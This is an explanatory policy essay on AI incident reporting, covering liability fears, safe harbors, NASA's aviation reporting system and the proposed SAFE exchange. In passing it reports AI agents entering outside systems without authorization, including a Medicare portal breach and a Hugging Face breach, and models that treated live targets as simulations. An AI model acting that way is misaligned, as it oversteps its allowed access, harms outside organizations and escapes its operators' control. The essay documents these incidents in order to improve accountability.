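Sean McGregor began work in 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms caused by AI. He expected companies and governments to contribute their own records, but eight years later most still haven't. Wei and Heim write that such databases often lack the details needed to learn from incidents, and that most of the top contributors to McGregor's database come from civil society. A volunteer who reads in a newspaper about a faulty dosing assistant can record the failure, but usually can't find out which version was running or what the tests had missed.

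McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes the companies' silence to legal risk. A plaintiff has to prove harm to win compensation for an injury, so a company's list of the harms its AI has caused is close to a list of possible claims, and plaintiffs can demand it in legal discovery. McGregor argues that this makes the companies best able to understand AI failures also the most reluctant to document them. He points to a March 2026 verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. Companies still collect some of the same information in complaints and bug reports, but don't label it as harm.

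Hoefer sees the same problem in the new federal guidance. A good after-action report shows what failed, what the engineers knew and when, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove the same things.

The incentive is real, but its size is hard to judge. McGregor's evidence is his long experience of asking companies for records, and a company might also refuse because it fears bad publicity or doesn't want to help competitors. Keeping no records is also risky, because a developer that can't tell which earlier doses its assistant got wrong will struggle to fix the assistant, and will look careless in court if the errors continue. Companies facing lawsuits also sometimes publish damaging information, as OpenAI did about its safeguards in long conversations.

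McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, in a way that doesn't add to the companies' liability. Suppose engineers at the dosing assistant's developer discover that it misreads decimals. A lawyer reviews the cases and tells the engineers to test decimals before every update. This makes future patients safer, but the family of a patient who has already received ten times the right dose may never learn that the company knew about the fault, and a rival whose assistant makes the same mistake won't hear about it. American hospitals have had a similar arrangement for years, with little evidence that the secrecy itself made care safer.

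McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems. Governments already collect and share information about software weaknesses, and companies mostly see this as in their interest. Records of harmful products are much harder to collect because they expose powerful companies to claims. He welcomed H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in mid-June 2026, which would define types of AI incident and set a path to federal reporting. The first steps would be voluntary, so they would not have obliged OpenAI to report anything.

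A reporting system that started with security incidents would be easier politically, but it would leave out many of the people with the most serious complaints. It might have recorded the Medicare breach, but it would have had no obvious place for ChatGPT's conversations with Adam Raine, which involved no security breach.

### Relief from regulators and relief from lawsuits

A safe harbor offers reduced penalties or liability to those who report under set conditions. GovAI proposes that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports. The White House has moved toward them, but unevenly.

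In March 2026 it asked Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to give AI companies what he called a "liability shield". After the October 9 warning, at a private White House meeting on November 12, task force officials advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. An unnamed official quoted in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) said the task force thought existing standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

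This offers relief only from regulators. The advice might persuade a federal agency not to fine a developer that reports a break-in, but it can't stop Hugging Face from suing OpenAI, or a family from suing over a death. It also doesn't bind state attorneys general, eight of whom sued OpenAI in October. So it doesn't solve McGregor's problem and could make it worse, because a company that accepts the offer writes a candid account for an agency, and a plaintiff may later obtain that account.

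The offer is also vague. American pilots can read in a published circular what they must do to avoid a penalty, but AI companies have only an anonymous description of advice given in a closed meeting. Five weeks earlier, the same task force had said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." A cautious lawyer would ask whether a report made in the eleventh month stays protected in the thirteenth, and whether a company loses protection if the incident turns out to be worse than it first thought.

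Bessent's objection is about who pays for harm. After prominent warnings that AI could cause human extinction, he said that companies wanted the government to take over their liability, which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. His objection is a strong argument against protecting companies from lawsuits, because the injured person would bear the cost and the company would have less reason to prevent the next injury. It is a weaker argument against waiving a fine when a company promptly reports an incident, since the victim can still sue.

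Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But courts have rarely applied that law to AI agents. Legal experts told Eastland (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026) that the law may not be strong enough and that few precedents show whether the developer or the user should pay. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal hacking law requires proof that the attacker meant to enter a computer without authorization, a requirement that is hard to apply when an AI agent decided to break in. Most of the reported attacks also exposed no personal data.

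This uncertainty also affects the case for relief, because a safe harbor attracts only those who fear what would happen without it. If companies face little risk of punishment for a break-in, the government has little to offer them in return for reporting it. They may well be more afraid of lawsuits over deaths and mental health crises, but those are the cases in which injured people would lose the most from relief.

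A legislature could also preserve the right to sue but bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence. English law treats HSSIB's reports roughly this way. The victim would then have to prove the case from logs and other records, so the compromise would be fair only if the law also made the company keep those records and hand them over.

### What pilots get for reporting

Supporters of AI incident reporting often cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System for pilots. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using it. An air traffic controller told him to stay out of a busy block of airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of the message, and he thought the controller had cleared him to enter. He clipped the corner of the airspace and nothing happened. He reported it because the same confusion could cause a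 collision on another day.

Accascina trusted the system because NASA protected his identity and had neither the power to punish him nor a commercial interest in the outcome. Filing promptly also earned him limited immunity from the FAA. Other pilots could learn from his report because NASA publishes its database, with identifying details removed, and a bulletin called *CALLBACK*.

NASA's system has a limited purpose. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually need opposite designs. They suggest a separate system for each purpose, much as the Institute of Medicine recommended for medical errors. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers, including flight attendants and technicians.

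Collecting reports from several sources also makes the record more complete. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, in which the FAA's systems captured about 91% of collisions. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7% from other sources.

The comparison with AI has two weaknesses. Justin Flores, a commenter on Accascina's article, pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane enter the wrong airspace whether or not the pilot reports it. A pilot who says nothing may still get caught, so the immunity is worth having. When an AI agent strays into an outside system during a test, the developer may be the only one who can tell. In the Medicare case, the agency that ran the portal hadn't noticed. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same immunity after so many disclosures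 of failed containment.

The other weakness is that NASA's protections exclude accidents and crimes, while most of the AI incidents that attracted attention in 2026 had a victim, even if the damage was small. A system that keeps reports of such incidents confidential needs some other way to inform the victim.

### The SAFE draft

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the most detailed attempt so far to copy the aviation model. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published the draft proposal for public comment on August 4, 2026. Hugging Face helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

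Members would report any incident in which an AI system enters another organization's systems without authorization, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes the draft's rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would therefore have to report a break-in even if its model had treated its environment as a simulation, as happened in several of Anthropic's incidents. The draft's threshold is much lower than California's, and the Hugging Face breach would clearly meet it.

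The draft would also make members keep records of the agents' prompts, actions, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software that runs an agent, which can record all its actions, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison is good, but flight recorders mainly serve accident investigations. NASA's system depends on pilots explaining what they thought they had heard, and SAFE would need similar explanations from engineers to learn why they had let a test continue.

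| | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual pilots and other aviation workers | Mainly companies and other organizations |
| Who receives the report | NASA, a public agency that can't punish anyone | A new body run by participating organizations, with governments as observers |
| Deadline | Ten days, to qualify for the penalty waiver | Four business days for a first confidential report, and 90 days for an update on repairs |
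| What the reporter gains | Limited immunity from the regulator | No formal protection |
| What the public sees | A database of anonymized reports, and bulletins | A preliminary factual report within 30 days "when appropriate", and some recommendations |

If OpenAI had followed this timetable after recording the Medicare breach on August 12, SAFE would have had a confidential report by August 18 and the public a first account by about September 11. Strangely, the draft sets a firm deadline for telling SAFE but not for telling the victim, in this case the agency. A company must tell the victim "as soon as possible", which leaves as much room for delay as England's "as soon as reasonably practicable".

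The lack of protection is the biggest difference from aviation. SAFE would promise to keep reports confidential, but without privilege a court could still demand them. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that companies want to take part anyway, and the alliance is relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats. That habit may work for attacks by outsiders, where the company sharing the information is usually a victim, but it will face a harder test when a company has to report that its own model attacked someone else.

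Accascina's main objection is to who would be in charge of SAFE. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in which no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. But the members include companies whose failures SAFE would analyze, and no public body would have NASA's role. He recalls that the American government handed coordination of internet addresses to a private organization in the late 1990s, and that it took about twenty years to settle who that organization should answer to. SAFE's early members would decide what counts as an incident, and members who join later may find those decisions hard to change. He wants public institutions to help write the categories and to distribute the lessons in countries with no founding members, but he doesn't want governments to run SAFE or read confidential reports.

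Accascina also asks who would decide what is "appropriate" to publish. A company might want to withhold details that attackers could use, which is reasonable for a time, or details that merely embarrass it. He proposes keeping individual reports confidential and making the lessons public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that someone else can review. The company could correct mistakes and point out dangers, but it would not decide alone whether publication is safe.
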